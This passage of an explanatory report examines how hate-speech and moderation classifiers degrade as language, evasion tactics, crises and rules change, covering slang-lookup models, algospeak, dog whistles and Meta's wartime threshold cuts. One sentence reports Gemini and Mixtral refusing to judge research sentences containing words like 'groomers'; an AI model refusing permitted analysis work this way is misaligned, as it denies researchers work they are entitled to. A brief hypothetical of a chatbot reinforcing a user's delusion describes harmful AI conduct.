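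The first test used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 for posts from 2017 to 0.603 for those from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the general decline to lexical overfit, since older word associations are more common in the training data than newer ones.

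This would differ from the temporal decay measured in the previous section. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so every post in the test predates that cutoff. If GPT-4o did worse on the 2022 posts because of their language, the reason would have to be that its training data contained too little recent text, rather than none.

A change in prevalence could also lower F1, as it did for the Italian tweets. The paper doesn't state what share of the posts was hateful each year, but its scores make it possible to work this out. The calculation below does not come from the paper. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post in any year. If it labelled everything non-hateful, its recall on non-hateful posts was 100% and its precision was simply the share of posts that were non-hateful, q. Its F1 on those posts was then

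F1 = 2q / (1 + q), which gives q = F1 / (2 − F1).

FLAN-T5-small almost never detected hate, so its F1 on non-hateful posts can be used to estimate the share of posts that were hateful. That F1 was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which means the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. Two other models that almost never detected hate give nearly the same estimates, 51% for 2017 and 30% for 2022.

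The table compares GPT-4o's F1 with that of a hypothetical classifier that has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in every year.

| Year | Hateful share (calculated) | F1 with constant error rates | GPT-4o's actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.762 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.70 | 0.713 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.674 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.65 | 0.640 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.631 |
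| 2022 | 29% | 0.63 | 0.603 |

The imaginary classifier loses about 0.13 and GPT-4o lost 0.16, so the change in prevalence alone could explain roughly four fifths of the drop. Based on GPT-4o's F1 scores for the two classes, its recall was an estimated 80% in both 2017 and 2022, so it seems to have missed about the same share of hate speech in both years. Its estimated false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%.

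Even the rise in false alarms may be due to chance. The 2017 scores of GPT-4o, Perspective API and several other models are all consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, half of them hateful. With 60 non-hateful posts, a false positive rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The same calculation gives a similar result for Perspective API. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.494 to 0.443, but its recall stayed at about 35% and its false positive rate at 7–8%. FLAN-T5-large, which had the largest fall in F1 of all 20 models, may actually have become worse at catching hate, since its recall fell from about 78% to 70%. However, the 2017 sample had 60 hateful posts, so this is weak evidence at best. The yearly test therefore provides little evidence that changing language made these models less accurate, but it can't rule out a moderate loss because the 2017 sample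 is so small.

### Swapping in a new word

The second test in the study avoids the prevalence problem by comparing 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that differ by one word. In one sentence of each pair, a word coined or given a new sense between 2020 and 2023 replaces an ordinary word with the same meaning. Examples include "doomscrolling" and "ice" (for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel). Both sentences should get the same label because they mean the same thing.

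Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large was the least stable, at 16%, and GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4%. Bigger models weren't consistently more stable. Perspective API did best, with changes on 2.9% of pairs and the highest macro F1, 0.707. A few models never changed their label, but only because they gave every sentence the same label. On average, models changed their label slightly more often for blends and other words built from existing parts (6.5%) than for old words with new senses (5.3%).

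These figures show that a single unfamiliar word can change a model's decision, but they are weak evidence of how often models miss hate speech. OpenAI's Moderation API gave every sentence the same label and had a macro F1 of 0.484, which implies that about 94% of the sentences were harmless and only about 20 of the 341 pairs were hateful. FLAN-T5-large changed its label on 16% of pairs, or about 55, so most of those must have been harmless sentences that it called toxic in one version and respectful in the other.

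The study also lacks a control in which one ordinary word replaces another. Language models can be sensitive to any small change in wording, so some of the instability might have appeared with a familiar synonym too. Such a control would show how much of it comes from the word being new.

### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these results?

Developers often judge a model by its score on a static benchmark, a fixed set of test posts that ignores when they were written. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that these scores are poor indicators of how well a model handles changing language. They compared the rankings of the 20 models on four static hate speech benchmarks with the rankings on their own two tests. A rank correlation of +1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Seven of the eight correlations are negative, from −0.07 to −0.31,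 and the eighth is +0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the study can't establish that models with better benchmark scores do worse on changing language.

The reported correlations also don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking the models by their published average on the yearly Reddit test and by their published score on each static benchmark gives correlations between +0.66 and +0.75. The same four models have the lowest scores on both the yearly test and HateXplain, one of the static benchmarks. On this evidence, a model that does well on a static benchmark will usually do well on the yearly test too.

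Exceptions near the top support a weaker version of the paper's argument, which is that a static benchmark can identify models that are bad at detecting hate speech and still greatly overstate how well a specialised classifier will do on real posts. Four of the models are versions of RoBERTa trained on successive rounds of examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. The version from the last round came first on HateCheck, a benchmark of short test sentences, with a macro F1 of 0.95, but it came ninth on the yearly Reddit posts, with 0.59. The version from the first round scored 0.60 on those posts, so three more rounds of difficult examples didn't help with ordinary posts.

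### Looking the word up

The clearest evidence that language models can miss new insults comes from Chinese. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) lists 974 terms that look harmless but carry a sexual, criminal, politically sensitive or insulting meaning. For example, "Android" is now used for people the speaker considers poor or tasteless, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The researchers tested moderation services and language models on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms and 134 harmless sentences containing new slang.

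Perspective API caught 5.9% of the toxic sentences that used new slang, and a moderation service from the Chinese company Baidu caught none. GPT-4o caught 55.8%, although it got 93% of decisions right on a separate set of ordinary toxic and harmless sentences. It flagged none of the 134 harmless sentences in the slang test, so all its mistakes there were missed abuse. Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, caught 91.8%. Newer models generally did better, which suggests that recent training data helps, but they also differ from older ones in size and general ability.

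Cui and colleagues then used 1,595 examples to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to pick out a suspicious term, search for it on Google and use the results to judge the whole sentence. They also trained a version that couldn't search, to separate the effect of searching from the effect of training.

They divided the terms into two groups by asking the original model to explain each one. A term counted as known if a human annotator found that the explanation captured its new meaning. The table shows the percentage of toxic sentences that each version caught.

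| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | All terms | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Trained, without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Trained, with search | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

Training accounted for 25 percentage points of the improvement, and search added another five. As expected, search helped more with unknown terms, adding nine points, than with known terms, where it added one. The system with search flagged only 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, so it didn't get these results by flagging all new slang.

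Training without search probably helped so much with unfamiliar terms because the test sentences share a style with the training sentences. A model can learn that an out-of-place noun applied to a person is often an insult, and so label the sentence correctly without understanding the word. The version without search correctly flagged a sentence containing a phrase that literally means "deep well ice" and sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but it explained the phrase as mocking someone for being emotionally cold. The wrong explanation might not matter to a platform that only removes posts, but it would matter to a reviewer or a user who appeals.

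Search can fail because the model must first identify which term to look up. It selected exactly the right term in 75% of cases, and its selection included the right term in 91%. In one failure, it cut a swear word in half and searched for a meaningless string. Search also can't ensure that the model judges context correctly. The system had information that "little fairy" can be used to sneer at women, but it allowed a sentence that used the term that way because the surrounding words sounded affectionate.

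Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, scored only one percentage point below the search system without any search or special training. The gap is five sentences out of 490, and the search system's own accuracy varied by about a point between runs. The search system's smaller model would cost a platform less to run, although each search adds time and expense. Further pre-training on recent text can also teach a model new words, but someone has to repeat it as the language changes, whereas a search engine's results update automatically.

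The researchers' method of choosing terms also favours search. They included a term only if another language model could identify its toxic meaning from the top nine Google results. The search system then looked up the same terms on Google, so the answer was nearly always available. For an insult that started in a private chat group last week, Google may return only pages about the word's innocent meaning, and a model that relies on them could become more confident in the wrong answer.

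## How does deliberate evasion differ from ordinary language change?

People would keep coining slang and finding new things to argue about even if nobody moderated them. An evader changes a post because of the classifier, so the classifier's success affects the posts it receives next. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that ordinary methods for handling drift account for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

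Organic drift makes p(x, y) depend on the date, while adversarial drift makes it depend on the classifier in use as well. If a team uses a chronological split to test a new classifier on last year's posts, the evasive posts in the test set were written to get past last year's classifier. The test may therefore give a fair picture of organic drift but overestimate recall in the weeks after launch, when people find out what the new classifier removes.

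### The evasion game

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up word weights like the simple classifier in the previous section. A word's weight is the logarithm of its probability in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail. The gap is the amount by which a flagged message's total exceeds the threshold. The spammer solves a small optimisation problem:

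minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap.

A spammer disguises a message only if doing so costs less than delivery is worth. Suppose delivery is worth 20 units, and each added innocent word costs 1 unit and lowers the message's spam score by 1. If the score must fall by 3 to pass the filter, the spammer adds three words. If it must fall by 25, the disguise would cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter catches it. A filter that can be beaten can therefore still be useful if it makes evasion expensive enough.

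A filter that knows this strategy can use it against the spammer. For each message x′ that looks innocent, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unchanged. A message that barely passes as legitimate becomes suspicious, because a spammer making no more changes than necessary would stop there. The table shows results for 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, when the spammer can add or replace up to 20 words and false alarms count ten times as much as missed spam.

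| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Dalvi and colleagues found that adding words to emails cut an ordinary filter's recall from 80% to zero. To imitate organic drift, they also trained their filters on one collection of emails and tested them on another. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on the second collection itself.

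The filter's near-perfect recovery depends on the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. Real evaders have to learn by posting and seeing what disappears, so recall should fall more slowly than in the table. Real moderation teams also have to guess which disguise evaders will use next, so recall should recover less.

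Dalvi and colleagues simulated spammers and a spam filter repeatedly adapting to each other. The spammers added words typical of legitimate mail. After the filter retrained on that spam, it stopped counting those words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them. The next round of spam didn't contain the words, so after retraining the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The simulation was simplified, in that spammers could only add words and each retraining used only the latest round of messages. But it suggests that a team that discards old examples at every update could reopen loopholes it had already closed.

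### Algospeak and the people who use it

Common disguises on social media include altered spellings, abbreviations, emoji and harmless words with a second meaning. When people use them to get past automated moderation, the result is often called algospeak. Examples include "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for killing or dying. The main drawback of these disguises is that fewer readers understand the message. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found that heavier disguise reduced both detection and understanding, though they used language models in place of human readers.

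Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, describes a cycle much like the one in the spam simulation. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, he explains that TikTok soon detects a respelled word, and people then move to new codes, images or gestures.

Many of these people aren't abusers. A sex educator may write "seggs", and someone grieving after a suicide may write "unalive", because they expect the filter to misread the usual word. The linguist Kendra Calhoun found that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language (University of Illinois, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, 2024). Those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups, and many of the study's examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. TikTok doesn't publish statistics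 that show how often such fears are justified, so algospeak is much better evidence of what people expect a filter to do than of how it actually behaves.

This makes blocklists a poor response. Suppose 10,000 videos use a substitute word for suicide and 300 of them encourage self-harm. Blocking the word removes those 300 along with 9,700 acceptable videos, a precision of 3%. The people who made the acceptable videos then need another word, so the false positives lead to more evasion.

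The spam game leaves these people out because it assumes that only spammers alter their messages. That assumption is partly why the filter in the table could treat disguises as evidence of spam without flagging more legitimate mail. On a platform where health educators and harassers use the same disguises, treating a disguise as evidence of abuse would penalize both groups.

### Hashtags after a ban

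In 2012 Instagram banned a number of hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues studied the respellings that followed (*#thyghgapp*, 2016). Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues used the same data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017). They analysed 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014 that contained one of 17 original tags or 672 variants of them. They measured how far each variant was from the original by counting the letters inserted, deleted or replaced, so "colour" is one edit away from "color".

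The share of posts with a variant was 13 percentage points higher after Instagram's ban, and the variants moved further from the original spellings over time. Ordinary slang might have changed the same way, so Stewart and colleagues looked at Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Variants appeared in 15% of the Twitter posts and 52% of the Instagram posts. There was also no significant change on Twitter at the time of the ban, which is strong evidence that the ban caused much of the respelling. But the Twitter sample had only 4,043 posts and began just three months before the ban, so a small change could have gone undetected.

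Evasion may not be the whole explanation even here. Newcomers used the most heavily altered spellings, while individual members tended to return to standard spelling the longer they stayed. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received slightly more likes. Some newcomers may have been banned users with new accounts, who had good reason to be careful. Others may have been showing that they belonged, as people have long done with slang.

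Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with the variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community. This comparison can't establish the headline's further claim that banning words "makes it worse", because people who were more seriously ill may have been more likely to keep posting after the ban. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable instead and showing links to sources of help. This would also give people less reason to disguise the tags.

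### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but has a hostile meaning for an in-group. "Soy", for example, can mock a man as liberal and therefore weak. Dog whistles hide their meaning from people as well as software, and American politicians relied on them long before social media.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, collected examples of dog whistles used with their coded meanings. They searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for the 340 dog whistles in a glossary and found about seven million matches. They gave GPT-4 a sample of 100,000 matches, along with each term's coded meaning, and asked it three times whether the writer was using that meaning. They kept only the 16,550 cases where all three answers were yes. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85% were correct.

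A blocklist would flag all 100,000 matches. If 85% of the 16,550 are correct, the method found about 14,000 coded uses among those matches, so most of what a blocklist flagged would be ordinary uses of the words unless GPT-4 missed more than about 70% of the coded ones.

Some of the method's errors came from gaps in the glossary, which defines "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, although some Reddit users had begun using the word for liberals. Most of the remaining errors involved people who referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned in 2001 that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. A classifier that can't distinguish between referring to a coded meaning and endorsing it will penalise people for objecting to a dog whistle.

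Kruk and colleagues also tested people and models without telling them which term to look for. Half of the 100 test sentences contained a dog whistle. Crowd workers judged 67% of cases correctly, while the best model, an early version of Google's Gemini, got 87%. When they also had to define the dog whistle, the scores fell to 47% and 74%. A platform therefore can't rely on ordinary reviewers to label coded language correctly, since many of them belong to the audience such language is meant to fool. Because of their safety training, Gemini and another model, Mixtral, sometimes refused to judge sentences with words such as "groomers".

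Newer models do better on some kinds of coded language, such as the Chinese slang in the previous section, but there is still a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but had lower precision, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1.

### Paying people to attack the classifier

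A team can look for a classifier's weaknesses before real evaders find them. In adversarial data collection, annotators try to write hateful posts that the current classifier passes and harmless posts that it flags, and they see how it labels each one. The team adds these examples to the training data with the correct labels, retrains the classifier and asks the annotators to attack the new version. Vidgen and colleagues ran four such rounds to build the 2021 dataset DynaHate, producing the four RoBERTa versions described in the previous section.

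The method is good at exposing weaknesses that ordinary training data would rarely reveal, and the classifier from the final round came first on HateCheck. It is also widely used. *HateBench* (2025) found that seven detectors accounted for 97% of a month's downloads of English hate speech detectors from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One of the seven was LFTW, from the DynaHate project.

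The main objection to adversarial rounds is that the examples don't resemble real traffic. Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that repeated rounds can create unrealistic data, and the later versions did no better than the first on ordinary Reddit posts. They also cite earlier research on question answering, where training on adversarial examples made models worse at ordinary ones. This is a plausible side effect, because annotators look for whatever fools the current model, however rare it is, and the data don't measure how often real users do the same thing. Annotators also can't use slang that doesn't exist yet. Adversarial rounds therefore prepare a classifier better for known kinds of trick than for ordinary language change, and a team that uses them still needs to test on its own traffic.

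### Telling the two apart

An analyst who finds an unfamiliar term in posts that a filter missed can check when the term appeared and who uses it. A substitute that becomes common just after a ban, as the banned word declines, is probably evasion. Evasion is more likely still if the substitute stays on the platform that imposed the ban and among the people affected, as the Instagram variants largely did. Terms that arise through ordinary language change can also get past a filter, but they are more likely to appear on several platforms at once and to have an origin unrelated to moderation. Cui and colleagues trace many toxic Chinese terms to games, films and news events, including one that began as the name of a criminal case and now refers to sexual violence.

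Timing is less useful when nobody outside the company knows when enforcement changed. Instagram didn't report the exact date of its hashtag ban, so researchers had to estimate it. People may also switch words before any enforcement takes place because of a rumour, or because they saw someone else do it. And a ban often follows a public controversy, which can itself change how people talk about a subject.

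Once a disguised term becomes popular, an analyst who looks only at its current users would get its origin wrong. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak’s grocery store* describes how algospeak has moved from content creators into journalism. Someone who picks up "unalive" from a news video may not be thinking about filters, so a word that began as adversarial drift can continue as organic drift.

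A platform can run a better test than outside researchers because it can introduce a new classifier in a few randomly chosen communities first and see whether substitutes become more common there than elsewhere. News events and general slang should affect both groups about equally, so a difference would point to evasion. The test would still underestimate the effect if users warned people in other communities, who then changed their wording too.

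## What happens when a crisis or a new technology creates abuse the classifier has never seen?

Wars, pandemics and contested elections cause abrupt drift, as in the German newspaper's comments in March 2020. Within days, people find new targets and new accusations, and the number of posts jumps. If posts rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the queue of 1,790 flagged posts in the first section's example would grow to 17,900. Nobody has labelled examples of the new abuse yet, and the reviewers are busy with the queue or don't speak the right language. A platform can build a new classifier, which takes months, or lower the threshold of the old one, which takes effect at once but removes more acceptable posts.

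### Anti-Asian abuse in 2020

*Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020) tracked English-language tweets about COVID-19 from January 2020. It found few hateful tweets about Asian people in January and February, then a spike between 16 and 19 March. Classifiers already in use had learned from text written before words such as "wuhanflu" existed.

*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) trained two versions of RoBERTa on general abuse from before the pandemic and tested them on two sets of pandemic tweets. In the set from He and colleagues, 85% of the hateful tweets were explicit, meaning a reader could recognise the abuse without knowing about the pandemic. In the other set, from *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020), only 8% of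 a sample of hostile tweets were explicit.

| Training data | Recall, mostly implicit abuse | Precision | Recall, mostly explicit abuse | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, before the pandemic | 21% | 39% | 78% | 61% |
| Tweets, before the pandemic | 23% | 46% | 73% | 57% |
| Pandemic tweets from Vidgen and colleagues | 73% | 72% | 58% | 77% |

The older classifiers still caught most of the explicit abuse because it contained familiar insults. They missed nearly four fifths of the mostly implicit abuse, including the claim that "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china". The classifier trained on pandemic tweets did much better on the mostly implicit abuse but worse on explicit abuse, so a platform would have needed it alongside the general classifier.

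The pandemic does not account for all of the gap. The study has no test of implicit abuse from before 2020, and the older classifiers might have missed much of that too. The datasets also define abuse differently, so a harsh claim about China's government may count as hostile in one and acceptable in another. But new vocabulary does seem to matter. A classifier trained on 2,319 tweets from He and colleagues' dataset, where most of the abuse was explicit, caught 66% of the mostly implicit abuse with a precision of 58%. The older classifiers did far worse with 44,000 and 62,000 training examples.

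Perspective API, a commercial service, had similar trouble. In *Stop Asian Hate!*, Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) ran it on 3,000 tweets from the second half of 2020. It missed most of the tweets that annotators considered abusive or hateful, even at a threshold of 0.5, which flags more tweets than the suggested 0.7. It was also more likely to flag tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, meaning rude or profane, than tweets they had labelled hateful.

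### From first reports to a classifier

The dataset from Vidgen and colleagues is a well-documented example of how a new category is created. News outlets had reported racism linked to COVID-19 by January 2020. In March, the researchers found that no training data existed for prejudice against East Asians. They collected tweets with 14 hashtags from 11 to 17 March, then added older tweets going back to 1 January. They released 20,000 labelled tweets and a classifier in May, about four months after the first reports.

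They first had to define the category. They wanted to allow criticism of governments, so they separated criticism from hostility. Under their rules, a tweet accusing the Chinese Communist Party of hiding information is criticism, but one saying that it's "just like" the party to hide information is hostility. They refined the definitions by going back and forth between earlier research and the tweets.

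To find enough examples, they drew half of the 20,000 tweets at random from their collection and half from tweets with one of 97 hashtags that at least one annotator had judged negative towards East Asia. Before labelling, they replaced each hashtag with a neutral marker such as "virus" or "East Asia", so that annotators would judge the text and the classifier wouldn't depend on hashtags that might soon disappear. This was sensible, since even among tweets with #fuckchina, only 67.5% were hostile.

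Two annotators labelled each tweet, and one of two experts settled the 22% of cases where they disagreed. The work took 26 annotators three weeks. The two annotators who worked with He and colleagues needed six weeks to label about 3,300 tweets. The larger team was faster because it had more people; in both projects each person labelled a little over 500 tweets a week. Vidgen and colleagues could also start quickly because all 26 annotators had at least four weeks of training from an earlier hate speech project. A platform that has to recruit and train annotators after a crisis begins will take longer.

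The classifier from Vidgen et al. reached an F1 of 0.83 across four classes, and its most common error was confusing hostility and criticism. He et al. reported an F1 of 0.76 for hateful tweets, but they had discarded every tweet on which their annotators disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. Both figures come from random splits of the data, so neither shows how long the classifiers would have stayed accurate.

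A team may not need 20,000 new labels. Nejadgholi and colleagues added 3,000 of the pandemic tweets to the Wikipedia training data, choosing those least like explicit abuse, as measured with the existing classifier. F1 on the mostly implicit set rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Adding all 16,000 available tweets gave slightly lower scores, 0.58 and 0.78. The 0.61 is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to decide how many tweets to add. Their tweets were also already labelled. A team starting with unlabelled tweets would need six weeks for one person to label 3,000 of them once, at 500 a week.

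### When the crisis is shorter than the labelling

Violence between Israelis and Palestinians escalated on 10 May 2021 and largely ended on 21 May. Vidgen and colleagues had needed longer than that for labelling alone, so Meta had to rely on the classifiers and reviewers it already had. Meta later commissioned a review of what happened from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings in September 2022.

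Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the preceding weeks. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, while more violating content in Hebrew stayed up. It named two possible causes of the wrongful removals: Arabic classifiers may make more errors on the Palestinian dialect, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand it.

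BSR presented these as causes for Meta to investigate, and the classifiers weren't the only difference between the languages. Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which reflect legal obligations, also led it to detect more Arabic content. The finding about Hebrew is less certain, because Meta had no measure of the violating content it missed and no prevalence figures for individual countries.

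Some errors lasted longer than the crisis. When content was wrongly removed, the user got a strike that could make their account harder to find, and the strike stayed unless they appealed. A blocklist also hid #AlAqsa from search results, though people were using the hashtag for the mosque in Jerusalem. A contractor had copied terms into the blocklist from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade.

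Meta's repairs took years. Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier since the crisis. But after war began in October 2023, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and colleagues (2023), reported that Meta's tools still struggled with Palestinian Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. According to Meta (2025), it began sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect in November 2024, three and a half years after the first crisis. It also decided not to track the prevalence of hate by target group, so its published prevalence figures can't show whether a crisis has increased antisemitic or Islamophobic content.

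### Lowering the threshold

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Instagram saw a surge of violent content and a five- to tenfold rise in comments in the region, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Meta responded by lowering its thresholds for hiding comments. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta normally hid a comment as hateful if its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories.

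The table shows how such cuts could affect 100,000 comments, 2,000 of which break the rules. The counts are invented and based on the assumption that the scores are accurate probabilities, so 40% of the comments with a score of 40% break the rules.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Violating | Acceptable | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 45% | 90% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1,450 | 550 | 73% | 73% |
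| 25% | 3,000 | 1,750 | 1,250 | 88% | 58% |

The first cut hides another 550 violating comments and 450 acceptable ones. The second hides another 300 violating comments and 700 acceptable ones. If the scores are accurate, the second cut will always hide more acceptable comments than violating ones, because it affects only comments with scores between 25% and 40%, and at least 60% of those must be acceptable.

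But a crisis can also make the scores inaccurate. Before the crisis, the odds that a comment is a violation are 4 to 1 at a score of 80%, 2 to 3 at 40% and 1 to 3 at 25%. Suppose violating comments then become six times as common relative to acceptable ones, and each kind otherwise looks the same as before. By Bayes' theorem, the odds at every score also rise sixfold, so a comment with a score of 40% now has odds of 4 to 1, the same as one with a score of 80% had before. A comment with a score of 25% would reach those odds if the increase were twelvefold.

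This somewhat supports Meta's explanation. A spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Even if that is right, the policy treats people unequally, because the share of acceptable comments that Meta hides depends on the threshold, not on how many other people break the rules. In the table, lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% raises that share from 0.6% to 1.3%. If the classifier is also less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected, the real difference could be larger. Meta could find out by having people who know the dialect label a random sample of comments with scores between 25% and 40%.

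Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined the effects in December 2023. It said the change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near a Gaza hospital. Meta's system automatically removed the video and rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

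The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. However, Meta said it rejected the appeal because of the classifier's "high confidence", so the post may have scored high enough to be removed under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal decision is a clearer problem. If the same score is used to decide both the removal and the appeal, the appeal can't correct the classifier's mistake, and successful appeals become an even weaker guide to the number of wrongful removals.

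How often such mistakes happened is unknown. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship of content about Palestine, but noted that they weren't necessarily representative. Meta limited some of the harm by withholding strikes when it automatically removed copies of videos its staff had already judged to break the rules. But the emergency thresholds, which Meta had described as temporary, were still in place on 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

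Automated systems can also remove too much when no one has lowered a threshold. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) describes how Meta took down activists' accounts in October 2026, as the activists were preparing nationwide protests in the United States. Meta apologised and blamed a spike in the accounts' "reading" behaviour. That suggests a system that monitors activity rather than a content classifier, but both can wrongly flag an unusual political event as abuse.

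### Convincing fakes in wartime

During the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in Haifa, Israel. Thubron reports in *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* that several users flagged the video, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it. Meta's labels for AI-generated content often depended on uploaders disclosing their use of AI, which someone trying to deceive people is unlikely to do.

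Reviewers were scarce here too, and the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* points out that fact-checkers struggle to review all deceptive content in time, especially in a crisis. NDTV's *Meta Pulled Up By Oversight Board For Weak AI Deepfake Labels* reports that in March 2026 the Board agreed the video didn't meet the standard for removal, but ruled that it should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. The Board also called for better detection tools and a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

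New technology doesn't always require a new category of abuse. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerned a deepfake, or realistic fake, of a local politician. The Board ruled that Meta should remove it as hate speech against refugees, which Meta's rules already banned. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes a second case, in which someone altered a television interview about menstrual health to ridicule the Muslim activist who was speaking. Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal. The Board recommended using signs of AI manipulation to decide which reports to review first. This might help sooner than a new abuse classifier, because a reviewer could then judge the video under whichever rule applies.

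### Harms without a label

A classifier can assign only the labels its developers chose, so enforcement statistics won't separately count a harm that has no label. The first evidence therefore has to come from users, journalists or staff who read conversations. The next steps are the same as for anti-Asian abuse in 2020, but some newer harms make each step harder.

Sexual deepfakes made with a chatbot are one example. In 2026 the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* listed a case in which the Board overturned Meta's decision about a reported AI-generated sexualised video on Instagram. A nudity classifier may recognise an explicit image, but it can't tell from the image whether the person is real or consented. Some harmful images contain no nudity. A safeguard classifier that checks requests has a similar problem, because a request to change the clothes in a photograph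 may contain no sexual words and may be innocent. A workable definition of this abuse has to cover identity and consent, and annotators need a way to check both.

It is even harder to define when a chatbot is reinforcing a delusion. Suppose a user believes that strangers are sending them secret messages, and over several weeks a chatbot agrees and helps them look for more. Each answer might look harmless alone, and the same exchange could come from someone writing a novel. Annotators would need to read whole conversations, perhaps with advice from clinicians, so they would label far fewer than 500 examples a week. The examples would also be hard to find. Vidgen and colleagues could search for hostile hashtags, but people who are losing touch with reality don't tag their conversations, and a search for words such as "delusion" would mostly find people asking about the subject.

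## What happens when the rules or the norms change?

In the cases so far, people changed what they posted. A platform can also change what it allows, so that the same post needs a different label, which is called label drift. New slang leaves a classifier's old training labels correct but incomplete, while a new rule makes some of them wrong. A classifier trained on those labels will repeat the errors even on posts that closely resemble its training data.

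### When a fifth of the labels flip

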